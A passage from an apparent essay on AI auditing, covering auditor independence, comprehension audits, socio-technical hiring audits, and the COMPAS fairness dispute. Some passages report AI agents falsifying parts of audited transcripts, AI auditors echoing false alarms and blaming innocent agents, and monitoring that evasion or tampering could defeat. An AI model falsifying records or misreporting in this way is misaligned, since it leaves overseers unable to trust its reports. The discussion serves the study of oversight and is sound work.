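If each misses 10% of faults, they both miss 1% when *ρ* is 0 and 10% when *ρ* is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. A related formula gives the number of independent opinions that *n* auditors are worth:

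*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

An earlier study found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, about 5% of faults would get past both the agent and the auditor. At 0.5, a panel of any size provides no more information than two independent votes. The judges in the study were scoring text rather than auditing, so 0.44 is only a rough guide. Human reviewers' misses are also correlated, because some faults are hard for anyone to find.

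Agreement among AI auditors can be weak evidence that they are right. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents agreed that a flaw was real before a single test showed that it did not exist. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw, and a human overruled them.

An AI auditor may also repeat what other agents tell it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested auditors built on two small models, which reviewed work by chains of AI agents. In 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm from any agent, the auditors made no accusations. When an agent had raised a false alarm, however, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one model and 62.6% with the other. A human who saw both the alarm and the audit report might mistake them for two independent findings.

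Somebody has to audit the AI auditor, and if that is another AI system, it needs auditing too. One way out is to plant known faults and count how many the auditor finds, as Treutlein and colleagues did. This works only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones. Another is to use ordinary code for whatever code can check. In Dong's tests, a program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 scientific reports that contradicted their own records. It caught none of the 25 reports in which the same wrong result appeared everywhere, whereas the AI auditor flagged 23 of them. The record of which items contain faults can also be wrong. When Dong read the auditor's flags on supposedly clean reports and data, some turned out to be real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

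### Grading the auditor's independence

A "third-party" auditor may still use the same model as the auditee, because the term describes only the relationship between them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects, including principal (whoever controls the auditor) and substrate (the models, tools and hosting on which an AI system depends).

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
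|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent or its operators review themselves | Another team in the same reporting line | An outside organisation that the auditee pays | A body appointed by a third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access |
| Substrate | Same model, tools and hosting | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI component, with fixed code for the key checks |
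| Evidence | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider or operator could alter | Signed records that reveal later changes | Records from secure hardware that also guards against invented entries |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. For example, a regulator's audit would get 0 if the auditor ran the auditee's model on the agent's own account of its work.

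Their main example is an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports any mismatch. If the agent certifies its own work every month, it scores 0 for principal, substrate and evidence. If the company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs, the scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit still gets 0 overall. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fooled the first agent would probably fool the second, and an operator could rewrite the logs. An outside firm that used another vendor's model, fixed code for the matching and secure records would score 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

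Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed in two of four categories, and none in the other two. They chose the input values rather than measuring them, and other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. On the same assumptions, an internal team with a different model and secure records would find and report at least 51.6% of the missed faults in every category, compared with 8.9% in the worst categories for an outside firm that uses the auditee's model. If these estimates are even roughly right, a buyer who asks only whether the auditor is external misses the more important questions of which model the auditor uses and whether the records are secure.

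Under this scheme, METR's investigation would score 0 or 1 for substrate wherever a finding rested only on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading, even though METR is outside OpenAI. The evidence was also flawed, because the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Petri moved from Anthropic to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026. This changes who controls the software, but whoever runs an audit still has to choose an auditor model that differs from the target.

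Audits with the same overall grade can differ widely in usefulness. In the calculations, audits with a grade of 1 range from useless to better than some with a grade of 2, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three numbers. They also warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Testing the people instead

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, respond to the same volume of AI output with nearly the opposite proposal. They would have human auditors test whether people at AI companies still understand the work they approve. AI writes at least three-quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. In the open-source AI projects they studied, human reviewers in June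 2026 were leaving 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as they had left on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code with no detected AI use. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so they treat the drop only as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

The auditors, preferably outsiders who work inside the company for months, first learn how it operates and follow its research. They then choose a piece of work to audit, such as a change to how the company trains a model, partly at random and partly by looking for signs of trouble. If staff poorly understand a quarter of projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one such project. If the share is one in twenty, the auditors need 90 random audits for the same chance.

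The people responsible get little notice, so they can't cram. They then attend a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes that resembles the oral defence of a thesis. They have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, and show that they have properly considered the results. At least one of them must have an adequate answer on every important point. No expert can fully explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so the audit requires only as much explanation as the field's current understanding allows.

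Staff may use AI tools in the meeting to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. Auditors may use AI to prepare and for supporting analysis during the meeting, but they must ask the questions and reach the grade from their own understanding, and be able to justify both. This is stricter than requiring a human signature, because a person can sign an AI-written report without being able to defend it. A review board would watch for auditors who rely too much on AI.

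The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the staff have fixed the problem. A whole unit can lose its permission to release after repeated failures, though individuals should face no discipline. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company competing with others has an obvious reason to resist or weaken the method. The method also needs auditors who know as much as the company's own specialists, and few such auditors exist.

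No company has tried it yet. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude wrote and they edited. They propose a three-month pilot at a leading AI company, with at least 22 audits and about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. The auditors would have no power to stop a release. If they found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, the pilot could not show whether there were none or the audits were bad at detecting them.

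## What does an audit of the model alone leave out?

Petri and comprehension audits examine a model or the company that builds it. But when an employer uses a ranking tool, other people decide much of what happens to an applicant, and a socio-technical audit covers them too. Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Eticas, told a 2022 conference that such an audit runs from the choice of training data to the moment a person handles the algorithm's decision, according to Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*. Shea Brown of BABL AI, another auditing firm, said there that most of the risk his firm finds lies where the algorithm interacts with a person. Auditors therefore have to ask that person how they interpret the output and what they do with it.

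Most measures for responsible AI don't assess the full system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

An auditor who ignores the people using a model can overstate or understate the system's bias. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss et al., 2026) cites research on a child-welfare risk score that caseworkers followed selectively. Their choices reduced the racial disparities, so audits of the score alone overstated the bias. Other research found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, so an auditor would learn little about their rulings by examining only the tool.

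### Seven stages in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency searches for candidates on TalentClue, a platform that belongs to an outside vendor. The audit used about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. They recorded details such as sex, age, education, salary band and how far the candidate got, but not skills, qualifications or work experience. A vacancy goes through seven stages:

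1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy with its requirements, hours and salary.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words. Nobody records which words.
4. TalentClue searches its database. The vendor keeps the matching and ranking rules secret, even from the agency. Analysts can filter by sex and age, and nobody records whether they do.
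5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles. The agency cannot see whom the search left out.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist, without written criteria or a record of the reasons.
7. The employer interviews and hires. The agency does not systematically collect the results.

Software selects candidates only in stages 4 and 5. An auditor who tested only the platform would learn nothing about the employer's requirements, the analyst's choice of words or the shortlist.

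### What the totals hid

Galdón-Clavell began with what an audit of overall outcomes would report. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. On that evidence the system treats men and women equally. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of job tell another story:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
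|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

American guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. EU and Spanish law set no such threshold. If analysts had shortlisted women at the men's rate, women would have gained about 20 places on shortlists per 1,000 entries in the middle salary band and about 29 per 1,000 for full-time jobs.

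Women also matched with worse-paid vacancies, whose minimum salary averaged €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men's matches. Women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors. The gap was statistically significant in 12 sectors, while chance alone would produce about one such gap. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points from matching to shortlisting.

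Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates even less often, in 3.51% of cases against 11.89% for men, but the 3.51% represents only about ten shortlistings from 285 entries. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, the search or the employers' requirements may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the dataset.

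The results also changed over time. In 2017 the shortlisting rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women, and by 2022 the gap was under 1.3 points, although nobody had documented retraining the software or trying to fix the problem. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over those years, probably because more people were competing for each vacancy. The halving alone would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too. An auditor could have reported a serious problem in 2017 and almost none in 2022.

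*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists general reasons for such drift. Incoming data change, users adapt their behaviour to the system's output, and people use the system in ways nobody planned.

### How much the wider scope added

Galdón-Clavell is only partly right to present these disparities as what a model-only audit misses. The overall hiring figure is not a test of the model, because analysts and employers have also made choices by the time anyone is hired. Nobody tested TalentClue itself, for example by running searches over made-up profiles that differed only in sex, so it may be fair or badly biased.

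A technical auditor with the same records could have found most of the disparities without talking to anybody, by dividing the records more finely. Even an overall figure for shortlisting would have been cause for concern in 2017.

The stage-by-stage examination found that the agency had no means of noticing discrimination, which no test of the model could have shown. The agency kept no record of search words, use of the sex and age filters, or the reasons for a shortlist. This is arguably the most useful finding, because the agency can start recording these things without the vendor's permission.

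The numbers have weaknesses too. One person can appear in many entries, so 497,000 entries carry less information than 497,000 separate people, and the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The hiring figure depends on results the agency did not collect systematically. Galdón-Clavell also reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, which is hard to reconcile with more than 240,000 entries each for men and women.

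Above all, without data on qualifications, the audit cannot separate the effects of the candidates' backgrounds, the platform and the analysts. The agency learns that women do worse in full-time jobs, but it cannot tell whether to retrain its analysts or replace its software.

### Changing what people see

An experiment can separate some of these causes. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) proposed combining an algorithm audit with a user audit. The algorithm audit is the usual test of inputs and outputs. In the user audit, the auditor varies what users see and observes how they respond. Lam and colleagues call an audit socio-technical only if it includes both, which is a narrower definition than Galdón-Clavell's.

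Lam and colleagues tried the method on targeted advertising. A browser extension recorded the adverts that 244 people received over a week. In the second week, it replaced each person's adverts with those meant for a randomly chosen partner. Average interest fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, which suggests that targeting works. After a week of exposure, however, people rated their partner's adverts about 17% more interesting than before, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. They infer that much of targeting's apparent success may come from repetition, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. An auditor who studied only the delivery algorithm would have had to treat people's tastes as fixed.

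The initial drop is better established than the recovery. In the main statistical model, the change of week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised adverts, not on how interested they were. The extension also didn't work on phones, where participants presumably kept seeing their own adverts.

A similar experiment in hiring could measure how much recruiters rely on the ranking by giving them the same applicants in different orders and recording whom they choose to interview. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) lists over-reliance among the effects that standard evaluations largely overlook. But shuffling the list for a live vacancy could keep somebody from getting a job. Lam and colleagues rule out similar experiments on judges for ethical as well as practical reasons. An auditor could use old vacancies instead, though recruiters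 may read more carefully when they know their choices have no consequences.

### When no measurement is the true one

To say that a system is inaccurate, an auditor needs a correct answer to compare its output with, and sometimes there isn't one. Harvey and colleagues studied motion capture, which is used by film studios, game studios and physiotherapists. Cameras track markers on a person's suit, and software infers the position of the skeleton. The researchers couldn't measure a living person's bones directly, so they compared the software's figures with tape measurements.

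The team treated neither motion capture nor the tape measure as the truth. They call this principle symmetry. It comes from the sociology of science, where researchers examine rival claims in the same way, as if either might be wrong. Before measuring anyone, the team spent a day training at a New York University studio and examined the assumptions behind each method. Developers of motion capture had relied largely on data from a few thin, male bodies. Tape measurement requires landmarks, such as the tip of the shoulder, to be equally easy to find on everyone.

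The team then measured 24 people, half of them twice. The tape and software measurements mostly differed by a consistent amount, and the person's sex made no significant difference. But the gap was larger for shoulder width in people with narrower shoulders and for height in taller people. An auditor who trusted the tape would have blamed the software for both. Harvey and colleagues point out that posture might have distorted the tape measurements instead. They call the results exploratory and do not say which method is wrong.

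Hiring has no true measure of a good employee either. A vendor might check its scores against the ratings that managers later give the people they hired. If the scores and ratings differ for older staff, the tool or the managers may be biased. A symmetrical auditor would investigate both. This helps the auditor decide where to look next, but a regulator deciding whether to ban the tool still needs to know whether the tool is biased. Harvey and colleagues accept that an audit meant to confirm a fault may need an explicit standard of truth.

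### The choices behind the model

Somebody at the vendor also had to decide what the ranking tool should look for, perhaps resemblance to the employer's past hires. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that audits against ethical principles miss such choices because they treat the model as separate from its makers' practices. For example, the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check its AI projects against its own principles. The auditor turned "fair" into specific statements, including one about using inclusive datasets, then looked for evidence in interviews and documents. Wu objects that such auditors start from a fixed list of values and arrive after the developers have finished, when it is hard to find out which alternatives the developers rejected and why.

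Wu spent October to December 2023 with the AI team of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that was building software to summarise international conferences. To decide what a summary should contain, the developers consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided the answers into key points and supporting facts. A colleague who reported on these conferences wanted to know only what was new since previous years. Anyone who tested the finished software for accuracy would have had to accept a handful of people's definition of a good summary.

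Wu proposes placing ethnographers (researchers who study people by living or working among them) inside AI companies to record such decisions as they happen. The case study shows that personal judgement shapes a model, but it doesn't show that recording this judgement would prevent harm. Nobody has yet tested the proposal as an audit method.

It also reduces the auditor's independence. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation and wrote instructions for one of the summarising models, so by the usual definition this could not have been a third-party audit. Wu noticed that the team let people see more if they could do more programming for it.

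### Where the system stops

Each of these audits leaves something out, and the auditor rarely decides alone what that is. The Barcelona audit could not examine the matching rules, because the vendor kept them secret, or employers' reasons for hiring, because there was no feedback from employers. The funding conditions limited it to bias and fairness, although an initial review had also identified possible risks in privacy and governance. Galdón-Clavell states all of these limits openly, but an applicant would have little reason to choose the same ones.

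In practice, what an audit covers often depends on what the auditors can access. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 publications on audits of how AI components fit with each other, their surroundings or other AI systems. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and developers took part in 46.6%, especially when the audit needed access to the data or the model. When one company had built its product on another's model, auditors usually assessed the product and the model separately, and the companies rarely worked together to trace a problem between them.

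Limiting an audit to the model gives the auditee some control over the verdict. A vendor can invite an auditor to examine a fair model without disclosing the settings its customers use. But a broader audit risks having no natural end, since an applicant's chances also depend on schools, housing and the economy.

An auditor can set the scope of an audit by starting from the claim they will sign and including whatever could plausibly make it false. To claim that "the platform returns equally qualified men and women equally often", the auditor must test the platform but need not interview employers. The broader claim that "this service does not disadvantage women" requires examining the analysts, the employers and probably the people who never registered. If the auditor cannot examine one of these, they have to narrow the claim. Selbst and colleagues' advice to disclose what lies inside the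 boundary would help readers more if auditors also named whoever excluded the rest.

### What the wider audit asks of the expert

A wider audit takes longer. Lam and colleagues needed two weeks of data from each participant and recommend four or more. Harvey and colleagues needed two weeks of fieldwork, after the day's training, to measure 24 people. The Barcelona audit appeared nearly four years after its last record, so the service may have changed since. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring, with support from independent evaluation providers. Eticas, an auditing firm, may benefit from that advice, but a gap that shrank by four-fifths in five years is a good reason to monitor continuously.

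A wider audit can also be harder to interpret. Davis and colleagues found that auditors claimed to assess 33 qualities in total, with an average of seven per publication. Fewer than 5% of the publications referred to an established standard or certification. Two auditors could examine the same hiring service, report on different things and both call the result a socio-technical audit. About two-thirds of the publications proposed a method rather than applying an existing one, so there is little evidence of how well most of these methods work.

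An audit with this wider scope still needs experts, both domain experts and technical specialists. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the publications divided the auditing among several roles, often without making clear who led the audit or was responsible for its conclusions.

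More fieldwork also gives auditors more opportunities to introduce errors. Harvey and colleagues were not motion-capture professionals, and they expected to place the markers less accurately than the studio's staff would. Their own errors may therefore have caused some of the disagreement between the camera and the tape. Similarly, if an auditor tries out a recruiter's software after a day's training and gets a poor shortlist, the cause might be the tool or the auditor's inexperience at recruiting.

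## Should an audit settle a question or open it to public argument?

People in the field disagree about what an audit report is for. Suppose an auditor finds that the ranking tool treats equally qualified men and women alike. Some would take this finding as an expert verdict that allows the employer to use the tool. Others would use it to start a public argument about whether the employer should rank people by software at all. A third group thinks both camps expect too much of audits and prefers laws that ban harmful uses.

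### A verdict that outsiders can rely on

Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for the expert verdict. For example, much of what a hospital needs to know before using a frontier model is secret, sometimes for good reason, since a full description of the model's safeguards can help people get around them. Even if the company published everything, the hospital would need specialists to interpret it. The hospital could take the company's word, but the company wants to sell the model, and its safety staff may be under pressure to approve the release on time. So somebody independent has to study the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Other hospitals, insurers and government agencies can then use that conclusion instead of each doing its own assessment.

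In return, Brundage and colleagues ask a lot of auditors. Lead auditors must not hold shares in the company, and their pay must not depend on the result. They choose their own measures and can widen the inquiry if their findings call for it. Ideally they register their questions and criteria before seeing any results, and they keep records that would let another auditor repeat the work. The company may correct factual errors in the draft. If it refuses access without good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against the company.

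The four assurance levels tell readers how much weight a verdict can bear:

| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
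| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, training logs, incident records and staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, all relevant staff and continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring |
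| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

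Stating the level should reduce what financial auditors call the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A reader who sees "level 1" can at least find out that the auditor took most of the company's statements at face value.

But the reader cannot check the auditor's reasoning. The company's board gets the full report, but the public gets only a summary, which the company itself may publish if the auditor attests that it is fair. Outsiders therefore depend on the auditor's expert authority.

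They also depend on the criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed, detailed criteria for frontier models yet. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, but a company can pass that check by having a lax policy.

### Matters of fact and matters of concern

The case for opening a question to public argument draws on a distinction made by the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A matter of fact is something people treat as settled. A matter of concern is the same thing together with the people, institutions and disagreements that brought it about and keep it going. Latour's example in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004) is the space shuttle Columbia. People took it for granted as a piece of engineering until it broke up in 2003. Thousands of people then searched for debris, and it became clear how many techniques, controls and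 institutions had kept the shuttle flying. Latour also points out that "thing" once meant an assembly where people settled disputes, as in the name of Iceland's parliament, the Althing.

Facts are still real. Latour wants critics to get closer to them by bringing together everyone and everything involved in them, and he regrets that so many academics have only tried to debunk them.

Geiger and colleagues apply the distinction between matters of fact and matters of concern to audits. An auditor who works on matters of fact tries to settle one empirical question, such as how often the ranking tool puts women in its top tenth. When auditors work on matters of concern, they expect people to disagree about what the question is. An applicant might care less about that figure than about why the tool looks for people who resemble past employees. On this view, an audit should give the public the means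 to keep asking such questions.

Geiger and colleagues think a verdict can work when everyone affected agrees on the standards, the methods, the categories of people and the use of the system. Without that agreement, an auditor who issues a verdict imposes one side's answer on the others.

### Three audits that left something open

Geiger and colleagues examine four attempted audits, including Gender Shades (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that label faces as female or male. All three were less accurate on faces that were both darker and more feminine. None of the companies disputed this, and Microsoft and IBM promised improvements. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the same systems. But critics of police surveillance did not want better facial recognition. They argued that police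 use it disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, where greater accuracy could make it more harmful.

The pymetrics audit, which caused the protests over payment and co-authorship, had a narrower aim. Job candidates play computer games, and the software picks those whose play resembles that of the employer's best current staff. The computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues inspected the code and data. They confirmed that pymetrics enforced the four-fifths rule, the 0.80 threshold in the American selection guidelines, but did not examine whether the games reveal anything about fitness for a job. They compared groups by sex and by race, but not by both together.

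Comparing pass rates only by sex and by race, and not by the two combined, can hide large disparities. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and 30% of Black women pass, compared with 50% of each other group. Women overall then pass 40% of the time and men 50%, a ratio of exactly 0.80, so the tool meets the rule for sex. The ratio for race is the same, so it meets that rule too. Yet Black women pass only 60% as often as everyone else. Wilson and colleagues replied that American regulators do not require the combined comparison. Geiger and colleagues answered that New York City, Canada and other places explicitly prohibit this kind of discrimination.

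ShotSpotter sells police forces a network of street microphones that alerts them to possible gunfire. The company has publicly claimed 97% accuracy, but its contract with one city guarantees 80%. It offered the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, a confidential look at its source code but no data, and the union declined. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center used police records instead and found that, over 21 months, 86% of police responses to the alerts ended with no report of a crime. But according to a study that ShotSpotter commissioned, somebody might have fired a gun even when officers filed no report.

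That objection is reasonable, since 86% is not a false alarm rate. A city could better estimate that rate by requiring a proper test in its contract. But residents would still disagree about whether the microphones bring too many police into poor neighbourhoods, which ShotSpotter's study did not address.

Geiger and colleagues say that only Gender Shades succeeded in the usual sense, where an audit either finds nothing wrong or gets the fault fixed. They credit it, the pymetrics audit and the ShotSpotter efforts with building the public's capacity to hold institutions to account, and the COMPAS audit with doing so in part. This second standard is generous. The pymetrics audit meets it because the controversy led an academic conference to adopt rules on conflicts of interest. The ShotSpotter efforts meet it because the company's secrecy motivated activists, even though nothing about the system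 changed. If a blocked audit counts as a success, the standard does little to help auditors improve. Gender Shades got results because the companies accepted a narrow factual finding, which supports using audits to settle questions. The same finding then gave Buolamwini and Gebru a platform for a much wider argument.

### How both sides could be right about COMPAS

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It draws on criminal records and up to 137 interview questions, including some about the defendant's childhood and friends. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years.

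Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. So its mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants with that rating reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants.

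The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, which Chouldechova (2017) sets out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Under predictive parity, people rated high risk are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. Under error rate balance, both groups have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders not rated high risk).

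An invented example shows how the definitions conflict. The tool below misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Get a high-risk rating | 500 | 400 |
| Get a high-risk rating and reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Get a high-risk rating and do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove right | 60% | 60% |
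| Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 600 = 27% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity, yet people in group A who would not reoffend are much more likely to get a high-risk rating than those in group B. If somebody adjusted the tool so that group A's false positive rate was also 27%, while it still rated the same 300 reoffenders high-risk, about 69% of group A's high-risk ratings would be correct, against 60% of group B's. A judge would have to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group.

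Chouldechova shows that no adjustment can avoid this. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the same for two groups but *p*, the reoffending rate, differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Putting those figures into the formula with each group's PPV and FNR gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off they preferred.

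Both definitions are reasonable because they answer different people's questions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the person making the decision, and error rate balance to the person the decision affects. A judge who sees a high-risk rating wants to know how likely it is to be right, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get that rating anyway.

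The choice between them can affect how long people serve. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high-risk rating a longer sentence. In the invented example, if the rating added a year, non-reoffenders in group A would serve 1.6 months more on average than those in group B.

An expert can correct mistakes in the data without ending the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the 63% and 59% are too high as well. But the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still held. The check was possible because ProPublica had published its data.

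Even the corrected figures cover only people whom police arrested and prosecutors charged. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects how police behave rather than how defendants do. ProPublica also found that the criminal records contained errors and that some judges interpreted scores selectively. Geiger and colleagues complain that computer scientists responded with many papers on fairness formulas but gave these problems much less attention.

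An auditor could report that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity but not error rate balance, and both ProPublica and Northpointe could accept that finding. To pass or fail the tool, the auditor would also have to decide who should bear the harm from its mistakes, and expertise in statistics doesn't entitle anyone to decide that alone.

### The case for firmer limits

*Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), from the policy research group AI Now Institute, rejects much of this approach. It argues that audits mostly require companies to inspect, document and disclose things, and need not forbid anything, so a rich company can easily treat them as a cost of doing business. Technology companies have been keen to publish their own auditing tools. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce supported voluntary frameworks and called prescriptive regulation premature.

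The work of finding harm falls on people with far less money than the companies they study. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has called reliance on under-resourced outsiders to police enormous companies a "fairly weak foundation". Outside researchers also often need a company's permission to study its systems. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

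Socio-technical audits could add to the burden, because they often ask affected people to help. The AI Now Institute warns that people can easily confuse taking part in an audit with having democratic control. Someone the ranking tool rejected might spend several evenings describing the experience to auditors and still have no say in whether the employer keeps the tool.

The institute prefers bright-line rules, which prohibit something outright. It also sees more value in narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the algorithm behind Trivago, a hotel-booking website. The regulator was checking whether the company had violated a clearly stated standard, and it could weigh the algorithm alongside other evidence. So the institute accepts expert findings of fact, as long as someone with public authority has set the standard first.

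The argument about burdens is a stronger objection to open-ended audits than to Brundage and colleagues' proposal. Under that proposal, the company opens its files to well-paid professionals, whereas ShotSpotter's critics had to piece together their evidence from public records.

The claim that audits displace firmer limits is harder to establish. The institute shows that industry is more comfortable with audits than with prohibitions, but it doesn't show that legislators would have passed prohibitions without the option of audits. It also credits Gender Shades and ProPublica's investigation with a pivotal role in building opposition to harmful systems. Prohibitions need auditors too. If a law banned facial analysis in hiring, somebody would have to examine hiring software to find which products used it.

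### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about what to do when nobody has agreed on the criteria. Brundage and colleagues would start with company policies, existing law and industry practice, and improve the criteria as they go. This makes sense when the alternative is no outside check, and people who disagree about much else may still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Geiger and colleagues would make the criteria part of the public argument. The AI Now Institute wants a clear standard of harm before the auditors start, because vague criteria let the company or its auditor focus on whatever threatens the company least.

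Some critics also object to a system however well it works, and better measurement cannot resolve their objection. Someone who opposed police facial recognition on these grounds had no reason to be pleased when its error rates fell. Brundage and colleagues don't oppose auditing for society-wide changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, but their audits are not designed to cover them. One of their audits could find a company's safeguards excellent even if the public had good reasons not to want its product.

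Someone must also choose the audit's scope. The hiring-software company HireVue paid for an independent audit that found no bias, but it did not let the auditors examine its most controversial features, including facial analysis. All three camps would object to this restriction. Brundage and colleagues would give the auditor more freedom to widen the inquiry, Geiger and colleagues would give the public a say, and the AI Now Institute would look to regulators and the law. A more independent auditor would have improved the HireVue audit but might still have overlooked something that matters to applicants.

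### A bounded verdict inside an open process

It may be possible to combine the expert verdict with the public argument. For the ranking tool, this could work as follows:

1. A public body with power over the employer asks applicants, recruiters and others what worries them. It decides whether the employer may rank people by software at all and, if so, which mistakes matter most.
2. The auditor turns the questions that evidence can answer into specific claims. The auditor publishes these before testing, along with the questions left out and the name of whoever excluded them.
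3. The auditor gets confidential access, tests the claims and gives a verdict on each. Each verdict states its level of assurance and the changes that would make it lapse.
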